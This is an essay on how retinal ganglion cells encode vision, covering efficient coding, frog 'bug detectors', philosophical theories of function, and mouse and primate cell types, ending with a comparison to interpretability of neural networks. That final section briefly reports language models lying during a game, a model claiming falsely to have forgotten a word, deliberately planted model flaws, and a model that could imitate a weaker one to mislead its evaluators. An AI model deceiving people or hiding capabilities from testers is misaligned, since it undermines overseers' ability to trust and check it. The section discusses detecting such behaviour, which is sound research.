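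Nonlinearity thus reduced correlations in the salamander and increased them in the marmoset, probably because it acts at different stages. A threshold applied after a cell sums its subunits makes the cell fire less often, so its spikes overlap less with its neighbours' spikes. Rectification before the sum makes the cell respond to texture, and a gaze shift brings texture to many cells at once. The flicker used in the salamander experiment also contained no gaze shifts.

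ON parasol cells also show that a filter's shape reveals little about the spikes. In the two marmoset studies, these cells' linear filters whitened the image more than those of any other group, but their responses were the least decorrelated.

Noise does not easily explain these correlations, although the theory predicts that a noisy retina should keep some redundancy. The light was bright, the responses were reliable, and the noise correlations were small. The most correlated type, the ON parasol cell, was also the most reliable. Karamanlis and colleagues leave open the possibility that correlated parasol cells help to correct noise in midget cells, but they doubt it because the two types send their signals along separate pathways at different speeds.

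### Two cell types or forty

Meister objects that the theory predicts one ON and one OFF type, whereas the mouse has about 40 types. The objection holds if every cell is a filter adapted to the same average statistics of natural scenes, because nothing in the theory would then require a third type.

Different assumptions can produce more types. Price and Gavornik (2022) write in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* that work published in 2018 offered a plausible explanation of multiple types by deriving them from natural movies instead of still images.

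A simple count shows why movement could matter. Suppose fine detail in a patch of the image requires 100 sampling points but only 2 updates a second, while coarse patterns require 4 points but 20 updates a second. A single cell type handling both would need 100 points updated 20 times a second, or 2,000 values a second. Two specialised types would need 100 × 2 + 4 × 20, or 280 values a second. An ON and an OFF version of each makes four types, a dense, slow pair and a sparse, fast pair. Midget and parasol cells differ in roughly this way.

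This is a good answer to the claim that the theory can never produce more than two types, but it does less to explain why there are 40. Further divisions by speed and size would presumably save less and less, and many mouse types differ in other ways, such as the direction of motion they prefer. The four most common primate types make up most of the cells in a primate retina, but a theory that explains only those four leaves most of the types unexplained.

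Meister also questions whether efficient coding is the right objective. By his figures, the cones can take in about a billion bits a second, while perception extracts about 10. If the system discards nearly everything, choosing what to keep may matter more than preserving information efficiently. On this view, each cell type selects a feature that some behaviour depends on.

Defenders of efficient coding have moved some way towards this position. Price and Gavornik describe a version of the theory in which the retina uses as few resources as possible while supplying the information that behaviour requires. This version could accommodate 40 types, but only if something outside the theory specifies what that information is. Otherwise, it does not predict how many types there should be.

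### Whether recordings could refute it

A theorist who is free to choose the constraints can make almost any response look efficient. Simoncelli and Olshausen give the general rule for a single cell without noise. If the average of some cost φ(r) is fixed, where r is the response, the most informative distribution of responses is

P(r) ∝ exp(−λφ(r))

where λ is a constant. If φ is the firing rate itself, the best distribution is exponential, with high rates progressively rarer. If the only limit is a maximum rate, the cell should use all rates equally often.

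Conversely, any distribution that an experimenter records is optimal if the cost is φ(r) = −log P(r). Suppose a cell fires no spikes in half of the time bins, one spike in a quarter and two in a quarter. With base-2 logarithms, the costs that make this distribution optimal are 1, 2 and 2. No recording of the cell's responses could contradict the claim that these are its costs. But the claim implies that a second spike adds no cost, which a physiologist could check by measuring the energy that spikes use.

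The theory can therefore be refuted when its ingredients are measured independently. Gupta's group came close to this by taking image statistics from photographs of mouse habitats and deriving predictions before testing them. If surrounds had been strongest where the mouse sees the ground, the result would have counted against that version of the theory.

A decisive test for the parasol cells would start from measurements of the noise in all the common cell types and the energy their spikes use. Researchers could then compare the real retina with a simulated one whose parasol cells are less correlated but fire as many spikes. The correlations would be a real departure from efficiency if the simulated retina conveyed more information about natural movies, and part of an efficient code if it conveyed less.

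Nobody can yet measure the information in a population of cells without strong modelling assumptions, because the measurement requires the probability of each pattern of spikes, and 200 cells have 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns in a single time bin. Price and Gavornik raise the same problem for the visual cortex. They concede that most individual tests are inconclusive but expect evidence to accumulate.

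Even a clear failure would refute only one objective. Karamanlis and colleagues suggest that the joint firing of parasol cells may signal that something relevant, such as an edge, has appeared. One cell's firing could also reflect a change in brightness, but a group firing together would be less ambiguous. Redundancy would then make the signal more reliable. To support that explanation, researchers would have to show that later neurons use the joint firing in this way.

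## Detecting features: from the frog's bug detector to cells with several uses

The main rival to efficient coding holds that ganglion cells pick out what an animal needs for some task, such as catching prey, and discard the rest. Physiologists call a cell that does this a feature detector. On this view, there are many types of ganglion cell because animals have many tasks. To apply the idea to a particular type, researchers have to identify which feature the cell detects and which task it serves. Both were hard to identify even in the original case, a cell in the frog.

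### The frog's bug detector

In 1953 Horace Barlow recorded from the frog's ON–OFF cells, which fire briefly when a light comes on and again when it goes off. They were very sensitive to movement, and their receptive fields were about the size of a fly within the frog's reach. Barlow concluded that they acted as "fly detectors".

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues argued that the usual test stimulus, a small spot of light, could give correct but misleading results. A spot has a size, an edge and a curvature as well as a brightness, and the cell might be responding to any of these. They compared the optic nerve to a man who reports cloud types to a weather station. Showing him flashes of light would not reveal his vocabulary.

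The team held each frog still in front of a grey metal bowl and moved objects over the inside of the bowl with a magnet on the outside. They recorded from fibres in the optic nerve and from the fibres' endings in the brain, and found four main groups:

- Contrast detectors keep firing while a sharp edge, moving or still, lies in the receptive field.
- Convexity detectors respond to small dark objects with a curved or cornered outline.
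- Moving-edge detectors respond to any edge, but only while it moves.
- Dimming detectors respond to a fall in brightness over a wide area.

The convexity detectors impressed the team most. Cells with a receptive field about 7 degrees wide did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide if it entered edge first, but responded well if it entered corner first. The cells responded best when the object crossing the field was about half as wide as the field, but they could respond to objects smaller than a twentieth of a degree. If the object stopped inside the field, the cells kept firing until the lights went out for a tenth of a second.

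In one test, the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and a convexity detector did not respond. The cell responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers".

These experiments show that the cell does not respond simply to dimming, because changes in the overall light had no effect, or simply to movement, because the moving photograph had no effect either. But the inference from "responds to small dark moving objects" to "perceives bugs" rested on a resemblance between the best stimulus and the frog's prey. Barlow had relied on the same kind of resemblance but had chosen a different cell, the ON–OFF cell. Lettvin and colleagues identified Barlow's ON–OFF cells with their moving-edge detectors,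 which respond to edges of almost any length.

Virgili and Marre describe the 1959 study as matching four cell types to four behaviours. The paper itself describes four operations on the image and ties only one of them to a particular task. None of its recordings came from a hunting frog, since the animals lay motionless on a cork platform.

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalls that neither he nor Keffer Hartline, who had also studied the frog's ganglion cells, at first believed much of the report. One surprise was that some cells responded to movement in only one direction. This reminded Barlow of an experiment he had done after reading that each of a frog's eyes triggers following movements in only one direction. He had checked whether the eye's ganglion cells responded only to movement in that direction, and dropped the idea when they did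 not. Some cells had seemed to prefer a direction, but it was usually not the one he had predicted, so he paid them little attention. He was not convinced that such cells existed until he and Richard Hill found them in the rabbit. His guess about the cells' purpose had suggested the right test, but it also led him to disregard part of the result.

Barlow remained wary of names that described a purpose. In 1964 he, Hill and William Levick endorsed many of Lettvin's ideas but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

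Later experiments on toads justified this caution. A toad snaps at a small bar that moves lengthwise, like a worm, but ignores the same bar when it moves broadside on. The ganglion cells do not make this distinction. Many of them respond more as the bar gets longer across its direction of movement, although this makes toads less likely to snap. Some neurons in the optic tectum, the brain region that receives most of the retina's output in these animals, respond more strongly to the worm-like movement. They combine signals from several ganglion cell types, and neurons in a neighbouring region inhibit them when the bar is long across its direction of movement. When experimenters damaged that region, both the tectal neurons and the toads became less selective. Otto-Joachim Grüsser concluded that no ganglion cell type in frogs or toads responds specifically to prey.

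### Flies, food or small dark moving things

Philosophers have for decades used a simplified frog, in which a retinal cell fires in response to a fly and the frog snaps, to ask what the firing represents. The answer determines which responses count as mistakes, as the table shows for four objects. The second column gives the response expected from Lettvin's tests.

| Object | Cell | If firing means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
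|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fly | Fires | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Dangling scrap of dark meat | Fires | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
| Moving pellet | Fires | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Fly that has not moved | Silent | Miss | Miss | Correct |

A recording fills in only the second column, and testing more objects would add rows without showing which of the last three columns is right. Having the fewest errors does not make the third reading correct, because any signal becomes error-free if its meaning is defined as whatever triggers it. Many philosophers think that a state that can never be mistaken does not represent anything.

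To allow for mistakes, many of them define a part's function by its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Larry Wright's early version from the 1970s, in which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Wright later conceded that this definition counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current keeps him from letting go, the definition implies that the function of his grip is to let current through him.

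Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defined function in terms of natural selection. In Neander's 1991 version, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused selection to favour the genes for it. Philosophers call this a selected effect. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. In the same way, a cell's response to a pellet can be a mistake.

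Robert Cummins defined function differently in 1975, as what a part contributes to some ability of the larger system, whatever the part's history. To find this causal-role function, a researcher chooses an ability, such as catching flies, and explains it by the abilities of the parts. The function depends on the ability chosen, so the same cell can have one function in explaining how the frog hunts and another in explaining how it avoids obstacles.

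Physiologists often mean Cummins's kind of function when they describe an experiment and the selected kind when they say what a cell is "for". They can test the first directly in the laboratory, but the second also requires evidence about the past.

Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that even a complete history would not be enough. Suppose all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at dark dots snap at the same things, eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring. Selection has favoured frogs that do both, so it seems unable to determine which of the two they were selected for.

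Fodor contrasts natural selection with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for their price at market, where the flowers with the largest roots also sell best. She selects for price and not for root size because price is what she has in mind, and she would still choose the flowers that sold best if they no longer had the largest roots. Natural selection has nothing in mind, so Fodor concludes that it cannot distinguish between descriptions that always apply to the same things.

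The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that makes such a distinction without having a mind. It sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes, and all the small balls happen to be green. The green balls reach the bottom because they are small. Repainting them would not change which balls fall, but enlarging them would. This is a good reply to Fodor when one property causes the result and the other merely accompanies it.

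The frog is a harder case because both properties are causes, at different points. Suppose that a snap uses 1 unit of energy, a fly supplies 10, and a fraction f of the small dark moving things are flies. The average gain from a snap is 10f − 1, so the frog gains 8 units per snap when f = 0.9 and loses 0.5 when f = 0.05. It therefore matters to the frog's survival that the objects are food. But size, darkness and movement make the cell fire, and it would fire at pellets just as well.

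Philosophers on both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about which fact fixes the meaning. Millikan looks to the systems that use the signal. A snap normally helps the frog only if there is food, so the signal means food. Neander looks to the system that produces the signal, whose job is to respond to small dark moving things. *Darwin and Disjunction* supports a reading nearer to Millikan's by pointing to foraging theory, the branch of biology that predicts what animals should eat. Only some descriptions of a representation show it as solving a problem of survival, and foraging theory's generalisations depend on those descriptions. In the example above, the formula includes the energy in a fly but not its colour. A physiologist who wants to explain the cell's wiring needs the description in terms of small dark moving things.

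Philosophers who share Neander's approach can still disagree about what a state represents. Neander's 2017 view is that a state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts this with the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, which assigns different contents. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* identifies the lack of determinate functions as the main objection to teleological theories.

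The same problem arises with more selective cells. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses dragonfly neurons that fire only when a target 1 or 2 degrees wide moves in a particular direction. Their activity makes the dragonfly turn onto a course that ends in a catch about 95% of the time. The link to hunting is far better established than it was for Lettvin's frog cells, but the neurons' successful response can still be described as detecting either "prey" or "a small target moving that way".

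Barlow added the possibility that the amount a cell fires expresses how certain it is that the cell's preferred event has occurred. In his 1969 calculation, an ideal ON cell has adapted to a steady average number of photons, and then the number rises. The cell's response is −log p, where p is the probability of at least that many photons if the light had not changed. With an average of 10 photons, 15 or more would arrive by chance about 8% of the time, which gives a response of 1.1 (using base-10 logarithms). With an average of 100, the chance of 150 or more is about two in a million, and the response is 5.7. The same 50% increase is therefore much better evidence of a change in brighter light. Barlow and Levick's recordings from cats showed a partly similar pattern, although the real cells' firing levelled off. The spikes could be read as a measure of the change in light or of confidence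 that it changed. The ganglion cell's firing is the same either way, so the answer depends on how the brain uses the spikes.

### One cell type, one job?

Names like "bug detector" also suggest that each cell type has a single job. The mouse's transient OFF-alpha cell, which helps trigger escape from looming shapes, has become the main test case for this idea in mammals.

In 2009 Thomas Münch, Botond Roska and colleagues showed that this cell responds to a dark shape that expands, as an approaching object does, but very little to one that moves sideways. OFF bipolar cells excite it where the image darkens, and an amacrine cell inhibits it where the image brightens. An expanding dark bar darkens the image at both edges, so it excites the cell without triggering this inhibition. A bar moving sideways darkens the image at its leading edge but brightens it at its trailing edge, so the inhibition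 largely cancels the excitation.

- An expanding bar darkens the image at both edges, so the total is 2 and the cell fires.
- A bar moving sideways darkens the image in front and brightens it behind, so the total is 0.
- A shrinking bar brightens the image at both edges, so the total is −2 and the cell stays silent.

A stationary dark spot that suddenly appears also darkens part of the image without brightening any of it. The circuit therefore explains why the cell responds to the flashed spots that Meister notes do not make mice flee.

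The amacrine cell in this circuit has more than one use. Virgili and Marre point out that the same connection between amacrine and bipolar cells carries signals from the rods in dim light and helps make the ganglion cell selective for approaching objects in daylight.

The evidence that the ganglion cell itself has several uses is less complete. Krishnamoorthy's group found that the cell fires a burst when an image returns to its old position, and Virgili and Marre count this as a sign of a second task. So far, though, the burst is only a second response in an isolated retina, and no experiment has shown that a mouse uses it. The behavioural evidence, such as Wang Fei's, concerns escape.

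Escape seems to depend on more than one cell type. The W3 cell also responds to looming objects, and Virgili and Marre cite a suggestion that W3 cells contribute more to detecting the threat and OFF-alpha cells more to measuring its speed. Both ganglion cell types receive input from the same kind of amacrine cell. Removing those amacrine cells disturbs both types and impairs the mouse's reaction, so the experiment cannot show how much each type contributes.

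Other cells respond to different features depending on the context. In 2007 Maria Geffen, Saskia de Vries and Meister reported that many salamander OFF cells briefly turn into ON cells. When the image far outside the receptive field shifted suddenly, as it does when the eyes move, the cells responded to brightening instead of dimming for about a tenth of a second. They receive input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, and the shift strengthens the ON input and weakens the OFF input. A burst from one of these cells therefore indicates brightening just after an eye movement but dimming half a second later. A neuron in the brain could interpret both bursts correctly only if it also received information about the shift.

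Stéphane Deny, Marre and colleagues found in 2017 that cells of one type can encode two features at the same time. They recorded a population of fast OFF cells in the rat retina while a bar moved unpredictably. Cells near the bar encoded its position, while those far from it were almost insensitive to its position but responded to changes in its speed. Physiologists call this multiplexing, a term borrowed from engineering for the use of one channel to carry several messages.

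These results count against a simple label such as "dimming detector", but they do not show that a cell has several jobs. Deny's group could describe the near and distant cells with a single model, and Geffen's cells follow one rule if the rule includes the surrounding image. Whether a complicated input–output function is one feature or two depends partly on how it is described. A cell has several jobs only if the animal uses its responses in several ways, and neither experiment included a behaving animal.

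### Midget cells, colour and fine detail

The midget cell, the most common ganglion cell in the primate retina, illustrates the same problem, though its inputs are much better known. Near the centre of gaze, its receptive field centre receives input from a single cone, which makes it well suited to fine detail. Most cones are either L cones, which are more sensitive to long (reddish) wavelengths, or M cones, which are more sensitive to medium (greenish) ones. A midget cell with an L cone in its centre and a mix of L and M cones in its surround will therefore also respond to colour, whether or not that is useful.

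In a simple model, the cell's signal is the light caught by its central L cone minus the average light caught by the surrounding cones, half of them L and half M. An idealised red light that covers the whole field excites only L cones, so the signal is 1 − ½ = ½. A white light over the same area excites both kinds equally and gives 1 − 1 = 0. But a white spot of half strength that falls only on the centre gives ½ − 0 = ½, the same as the red light. The cell's response therefore mixes colour with fine detail, and only a comparison with other cells can separate them.

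Vision scientists have long disagreed about whether the brain makes that comparison. Some think midget cells supply both colour and fine detail. Others think most midget cells serve fine detail, while a smaller group of cells supplies the colours people see.

Farther from the centre of gaze, the centre of a midget cell's receptive field takes input from several cones. If these were mostly L or mostly M cones, that would suggest a circuit adapted for colour, while a random mixture would suggest that colour was a by-product. In 2010 Greg Field, E. J. Chichilnisky and colleagues tested this in macaques by recording complete populations of several ganglion cell types. Their stimulus was fine enough to identify the location, kind and strength of each cone's input to each cell.

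Midget cells favoured one kind of cone slightly more than chance predicted, even after the team allowed for clumps of cones. OFF midget cells often received strong input from the third kind of cone, which is sensitive to short wavelengths, while ON midget cells rarely did.

Both sides could explain a small preference, either as an adaptation for colour that develops imperfectly or as a side effect of how cells grow their connections. In 2018 Lauren Wool, Dennis Dacey and colleagues concluded from their own recordings that random wiring was enough to explain the red–green responses of midget cells. Even perfectly selective wiring would not have shown that the brain uses the signal to see colour. Random wiring would not rule this out either, because a later neuron can still learn or inherit the right weights for a random input.

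Experiments on perception test more directly what the cells are used for. In the early 1990s William Merigan and colleagues damaged the layers of the monkey's thalamus that receive most of the midget cells' output. The monkeys lost both fine detail and sensitivity to colour, so both depend on that pathway. The same cells could carry both kinds of information, or two groups of cells could send their signals through the same layers. In 2016 Ramkumar Sabesan, Austin Roorda and colleagues shone tiny spots of light on single cones in people's eyes and asked what they saw. Most of the cones produced a sensation of white, and a smaller number consistently produced red or green. The team took this as support for separate pathways. But each cone feeds several types of ganglion cell, so the experiment does not identify the cells responsible, and the brain could have created the separation later.

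### Dedicated channels, shared channels and no labels at all

The case for a dedicated channel is strongest for the cells that help stabilise gaze. Meister cites a genetically identified type of mouse ganglion cell that responds to slow image movement and sends its fibres specifically to the accessory optic system. This group of brain regions measures how far the image is slipping across the retina and drives compensating eye movements. Virgili and Marre accept that ON direction-selective cells seem to cause this reflex. The cells' response, the destination of their fibres and the behaviour are all consistent with the same task. Barlow had looked for such a match in the frog's ON–OFF cells but did not find it.

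Few other types have evidence of all three kinds. Virgili and Marre therefore propose a many-to-many mapping, in which each task draws on several cell types and each type may contribute to several tasks. They cite a 2024 study of fruit flies in which overlapping sets of visual neurons drive different social behaviours. A dedicated channel is then the special case of a cell type that serves only one task. Efficient coding is close to the opposite case, because a cell that serves a great many tasks does best to transmit as much general information as possible. Virgili and Marre suggest that this is why efficient coding works fairly well for midget and parasol cells.

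For the cells in between, they recommend choosing a natural task, such as catching a cricket, and asking how much each type contributes to it. The choice of task changes what counts as noise. Suppose that, in one cell's response, the prey's position accounts for a variance of 1, everything else in the scene for 4, and random variation for 0.1. Usually, all variance from the stimulus counts as signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 5/0.1 = 50. If only the prey's position matters, the rest of the scene counts as noise, and the ratio is 1/(4 + 0.1) ≈ 0.24. A cell that looks almost noiseless in an ordinary recording can therefore be very noisy for the task, and the best way to encode the image may be quite different, as it is in dim light.

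This proposal is easier to test than a general appeal to usefulness, because researchers can use it to rank the cell types for a task before they interfere with any of them. Without such predictions it explains too little, because 40 cell types and 10 tasks give 400 possible links, and some pattern of links would fit almost any results. Virgili and Marre also accept that some types may respond to features that correspond to no single task, because evolution has shaped them for several at once.

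Meister is more sceptical. He objects to giving each interneuron its own job and argues more generally that the retinal circuit works as a whole. He uses the word "microphrenology" for claims that a particular cell type carries out a particular behavioural function. He is less strict about ganglion cells, calling it an attractive hypothesis that each type computes a feature for some behavioural need, as the slow-motion cells might, but he expects most behaviours to depend on several types whose signals the brain combines. His view of ganglion cells is fairly close to Virgili and Marre's, and he disagrees with them more about whether it is worth sorting the circuit by task at all.

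### What silencing a cell type can show

Researchers can now disable chosen groups of ganglion cells and watch how the animal behaves, which gives evidence about the cells' use that recordings cannot. In 2021 Keith Johnson, Daniel Kerschensteiner and colleagues destroyed the ganglion cells that connect each eye to the same side of the brain in mice. These cells are less than 2% of the total, but without them the mice became much worse at hunting crickets. The group contained nine cell types, and recordings suggested that five of them reliably signalled prey. The experiment shows that the group matters for hunting, but not which types the mice relied on.

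Disabling a single cell type would narrow this down. If the mice then hunted badly but still fled from looming shapes and followed moving stripes with their eyes, the type would be necessary for something specific to hunting. The case would be stronger if disabling another type impaired those two responses but left hunting intact.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Mice that hunt as well as before may have relied on the silenced cells and then switched to others that carry similar information. Testing pairs of cell types would reveal some of these substitutions, but 40 types form 780 pairs, and each pair would have to be tested in every task of interest. In natural behaviour, unlike in experiments on a retina in a dish, what the animal does also affects what it sees. A mouse that loses track of a cricket early in the chase sees different images for the rest of it, so a small deficit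 at the start can look like a failure of the whole hunt.

Silencing a cell also removes all of its signals at once. If silencing stopped a mouse from catching crickets, the mouse might have needed the cell's response to small objects, its response to a change in speed, or its silence at some moment when other cells were firing. To separate these possibilities, experimenters would have to alter the cell's firing at chosen times instead of stopping it entirely.

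The result would show that the cell has a function in Cummins's sense, because it contributes to hunting in the mice and conditions tested. It would not settle whether the cell represents crickets, food or small moving things, since losing the cell would impair hunting in all three cases. It also would not show that natural selection kept the cell for hunting. Comparing species could help answer that question, for instance by showing whether the cell has changed or disappeared in related animals that live on seeds.

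## Does the lesson carry over to artificial networks?

Interpretability researchers can read the activation of every unit in an artificial network, change it, and run the same input again. Retinal physiologists have never had this kind of access to a whole circuit. How much it settles depends on the claim. Researchers make at least three kinds of claim about networks, and each needs different evidence:

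- This pattern of activations represents X.
- This circuit, meaning a group of units and the connections between them, carries out algorithm Y.
- The model as a whole lacks property Z.

### What a pattern of activations represents

Researchers usually get evidence that a pattern represents something by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes are essentially the same method neuroscientists use to decode patterns in brain scans.

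A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a property, but the network may not use it. Suppose one hidden unit carries the length of a sentence, another carries its politeness, and the output depends only on length. A probe can recover politeness perfectly, yet setting the politeness unit to zero does not change the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat whether information is represented and whether it is used as separate questions. They cite work showing that networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Similarly, ganglion cells' spikes may contain information that the brain does not use.

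Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank the possible evidence by strength, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- **Observation.** If the activations in a layer predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer. The layer need not cause it, because something computed earlier could affect both.
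- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal under the tested conditions. It may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new tricks for getting round the refusal.
- **Counterfactual.** For one prompt that the model wrongly answered, researchers can ask which change would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that prompt but need not hold for others.

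A claim that a pattern "represents refusal" usually implies that later layers use it, so it needs at least an intervention.

### Which algorithm a circuit carries out

Interventions can show that a circuit matters without showing what it does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies locate an important component and treat that as the explanation. Their main example is factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They cite evidence that finding where a language model carries a fact does not guarantee that changing that part of the model will edit the fact.

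A fuller explanation would spell out the steps. In a simplified version of one algorithm that Vilas and colleagues discuss, the network raises the score of every word linked to "France", raises the score of every word linked to "capital", and picks the word with the highest total:

| Word | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| French | 2 | 0 | 2 |
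| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A rival to the adding algorithm stores "capital of France" as a single entry and looks it up. Both algorithms give "Paris", and both fail if researchers destroy the circuit. But if researchers remove only the contribution from "capital", the adding algorithm leaves "Paris" and "French" tied at 2, while the lookup algorithm finds no entry and favours neither word over other answers. An experiment has to distinguish an algorithm from its rivals in this way to support a claim about it.

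Networks can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed attention heads, which move information between words in a language model, and found that later components partly made up for the loss. Suppose component A contributes 1 to the output and a backup, B, contributes 1 − A. The intact network outputs 1 + 0 = 1. Without A, it outputs 0 + 1 = 1, so A appears to do nothing, although it produced the intact network's entire output. Holding B at 0 while removing A reveals A's role, because the output then falls to 0.

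Removing a part can also exaggerate its importance. A zebra finch's singing breaks down when experimenters suddenly silence one song region in its brain, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals.

### What a model lacks

The most important safety claims are often about absence, for example that a model has no tendency to deceive. They are also the hardest to support, because finding nothing is evidence only if the method would have found the property had it been there.

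Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that an observer that cannot distinguish two states of a system cannot establish that the system fails to distinguish them. Suppose two activations in a model are (1, 0) when it answers honestly and (0, 1) when it lies. A probe that reads only their sum gets 1 in both cases, but a probe that reads each activation separately would detect the difference.

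*The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a public collection of features to examine language models that lied during a game. Features are patterns of activation, and another program had found and labelled the ones in this collection. Most features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during the lies. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The labels may have been wrong, or the models may have produced these lies by some other route, so an inactive "deception" feature is poor evidence of honesty.

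To say that a model never misbehaves is to make a claim about every possible input. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a test of 100,000 randomly chosen prompts will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time. Retinal physiologists had a similar problem. ON starburst cells seemed not to need the inhibition they receive, until experiments with a flickering background showed that they did.

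Unlike a retina, an artificial network might adjust its responses to mislead the person testing it. Mahran shows that a model able to make every distinction its evaluator can make could imitate a less capable model exactly, and no test of its behaviour would reveal this.

### How access compares

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to attempt a systematic account of what happens inside neural networks, lists the advantages of studying these networks rather than brains. The table below includes most of his list and adds access to the later neurons and the training objective.

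| Kind of access | Retina | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Spikes of about 80–95% of the ganglion cells in a small salamander patch, with almost nothing from individual interneurons | Every unit, for any input, without recording noise |
| Weights | Partial wiring maps that do not give the strength of synapses | Every connection and its exact strength |
| Exact repetition | Hours with the same cells, whose responses vary and adapt | The same result every time, in any laboratory that has a copy |
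| Choice of inputs | Any image the equipment can show, but only as many as fit into the recording | Any input, by the million, including inputs designed to excite a chosen unit |
| Precise interventions | Possible for some cells, but drugs and genetic changes often affect several types | Any activation or weight set to any value |
| Downstream reader | In the brain, and absent from a retina in a dish | Later layers, which are equally readable |
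| Training objective | None written down, since evolution shaped the circuit | Written down by the developers |

Some entries in the table need qualifying. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so exact repetition requires fixing the random numbers as well as the prompt. Access to the neurons that receive the retina's output is also improving. *High-density electrode recordings reveal strong and specific connections between retinal ganglion cells* (Sibille, Gehr and colleagues, 2022) traced connections from retinal ganglion cells to neurons in the midbrain. Only people who have the network's weights get the access described in the right-hand column. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model sees less of its workings than a physiologist sees of a retina.

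Designing an input to excite a unit helps to separate the features that cause its response from those that merely accompany them. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear or only fur. Olah starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. Physiologists have tried the same with a network that stands in for the real neurons, but Olah warns that the resulting images may contain details that excite only the network and not the neurons.

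One of the advantages Olah describes applies better to the image networks of the time than to language models. Networks that apply the same filter at every position have far fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts only about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A researcher can examine that many units one by one. Language models also reuse their weights at every word, but their individual units often respond to many unrelated things.

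### The optimistic case

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) argues that researchers can overcome this problem too. He is the same Dario Amodei who worked on the 2012 salamander recording, since the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists a Princeton doctorate on recording and modelling neural circuits.

Amodei attributes the mixed responses of single units to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers can separate many of these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. 30 million would be about 3% of that.

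Researchers have also traced how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and challenged others to find it. Several teams did, some with the help of interpretability tools.

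Amodei wants something like a brain scan for AI models that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He also encouraged neuroscientists to join the field because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from biological ones.

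The interventions give this optimism some support. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a test in which Claude claimed to have forgotten a word, though its design does not allow it to forget. Researchers found a feature associated with internal conflict that was active just before the answer. When they set this feature to twice its maximum value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. No retinal experiment can adjust a distributed pattern so precisely. But raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Both features can influence the answer, so neither result identifies the mechanism behind the original false claim.

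Progress towards a general scan is also uneven. In July 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models* still found that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

### A pessimistic argument from the retina

The retina's history suggests an argument against expecting too much from full access:

1. Recordings of the retina's output were nearly complete.
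2. Disputes about what its cells compute outlasted those recordings for reasons other than missing data.
3. The same reasons apply to artificial networks.
4. So full access to a network's activations does not by itself settle what the network computes.

The retinal recordings were complete only in a limited sense. A study of an artificial network equivalent to the salamander recordings would cover one layer in a small part of the network, with no reliable record of the earlier layers and with the later layers disconnected. Nobody has recorded the retinal equivalent of every activation in a network, so research on the retina cannot show that disputes would persist with such complete data.

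Missing data also explains more of the disputes than the argument implies. Physiologists disagreed about how starburst cells inhibit direction-selective cells until a wiring diagram showed far more contacts on one side than on the other. Blocking certain interneurons with a drug showed that inhibition controls the timing of the response to a missing flash in mice. Ströh and colleagues recovered all 15 known types of bipolar cells from their shapes alone in the newest large wiring map. In each case, progress came from data that recordings of the output could not provide.

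Other disputes had different causes. Recording more cells could not have made the test for a critical point conclusive, because ordinary correlations produce the same result. It also could not have settled whether a 13% gain in decoded information is large, or whether a frog's cell signals "fly" or "small dark moving thing". The second premise is therefore true of only some disputes.

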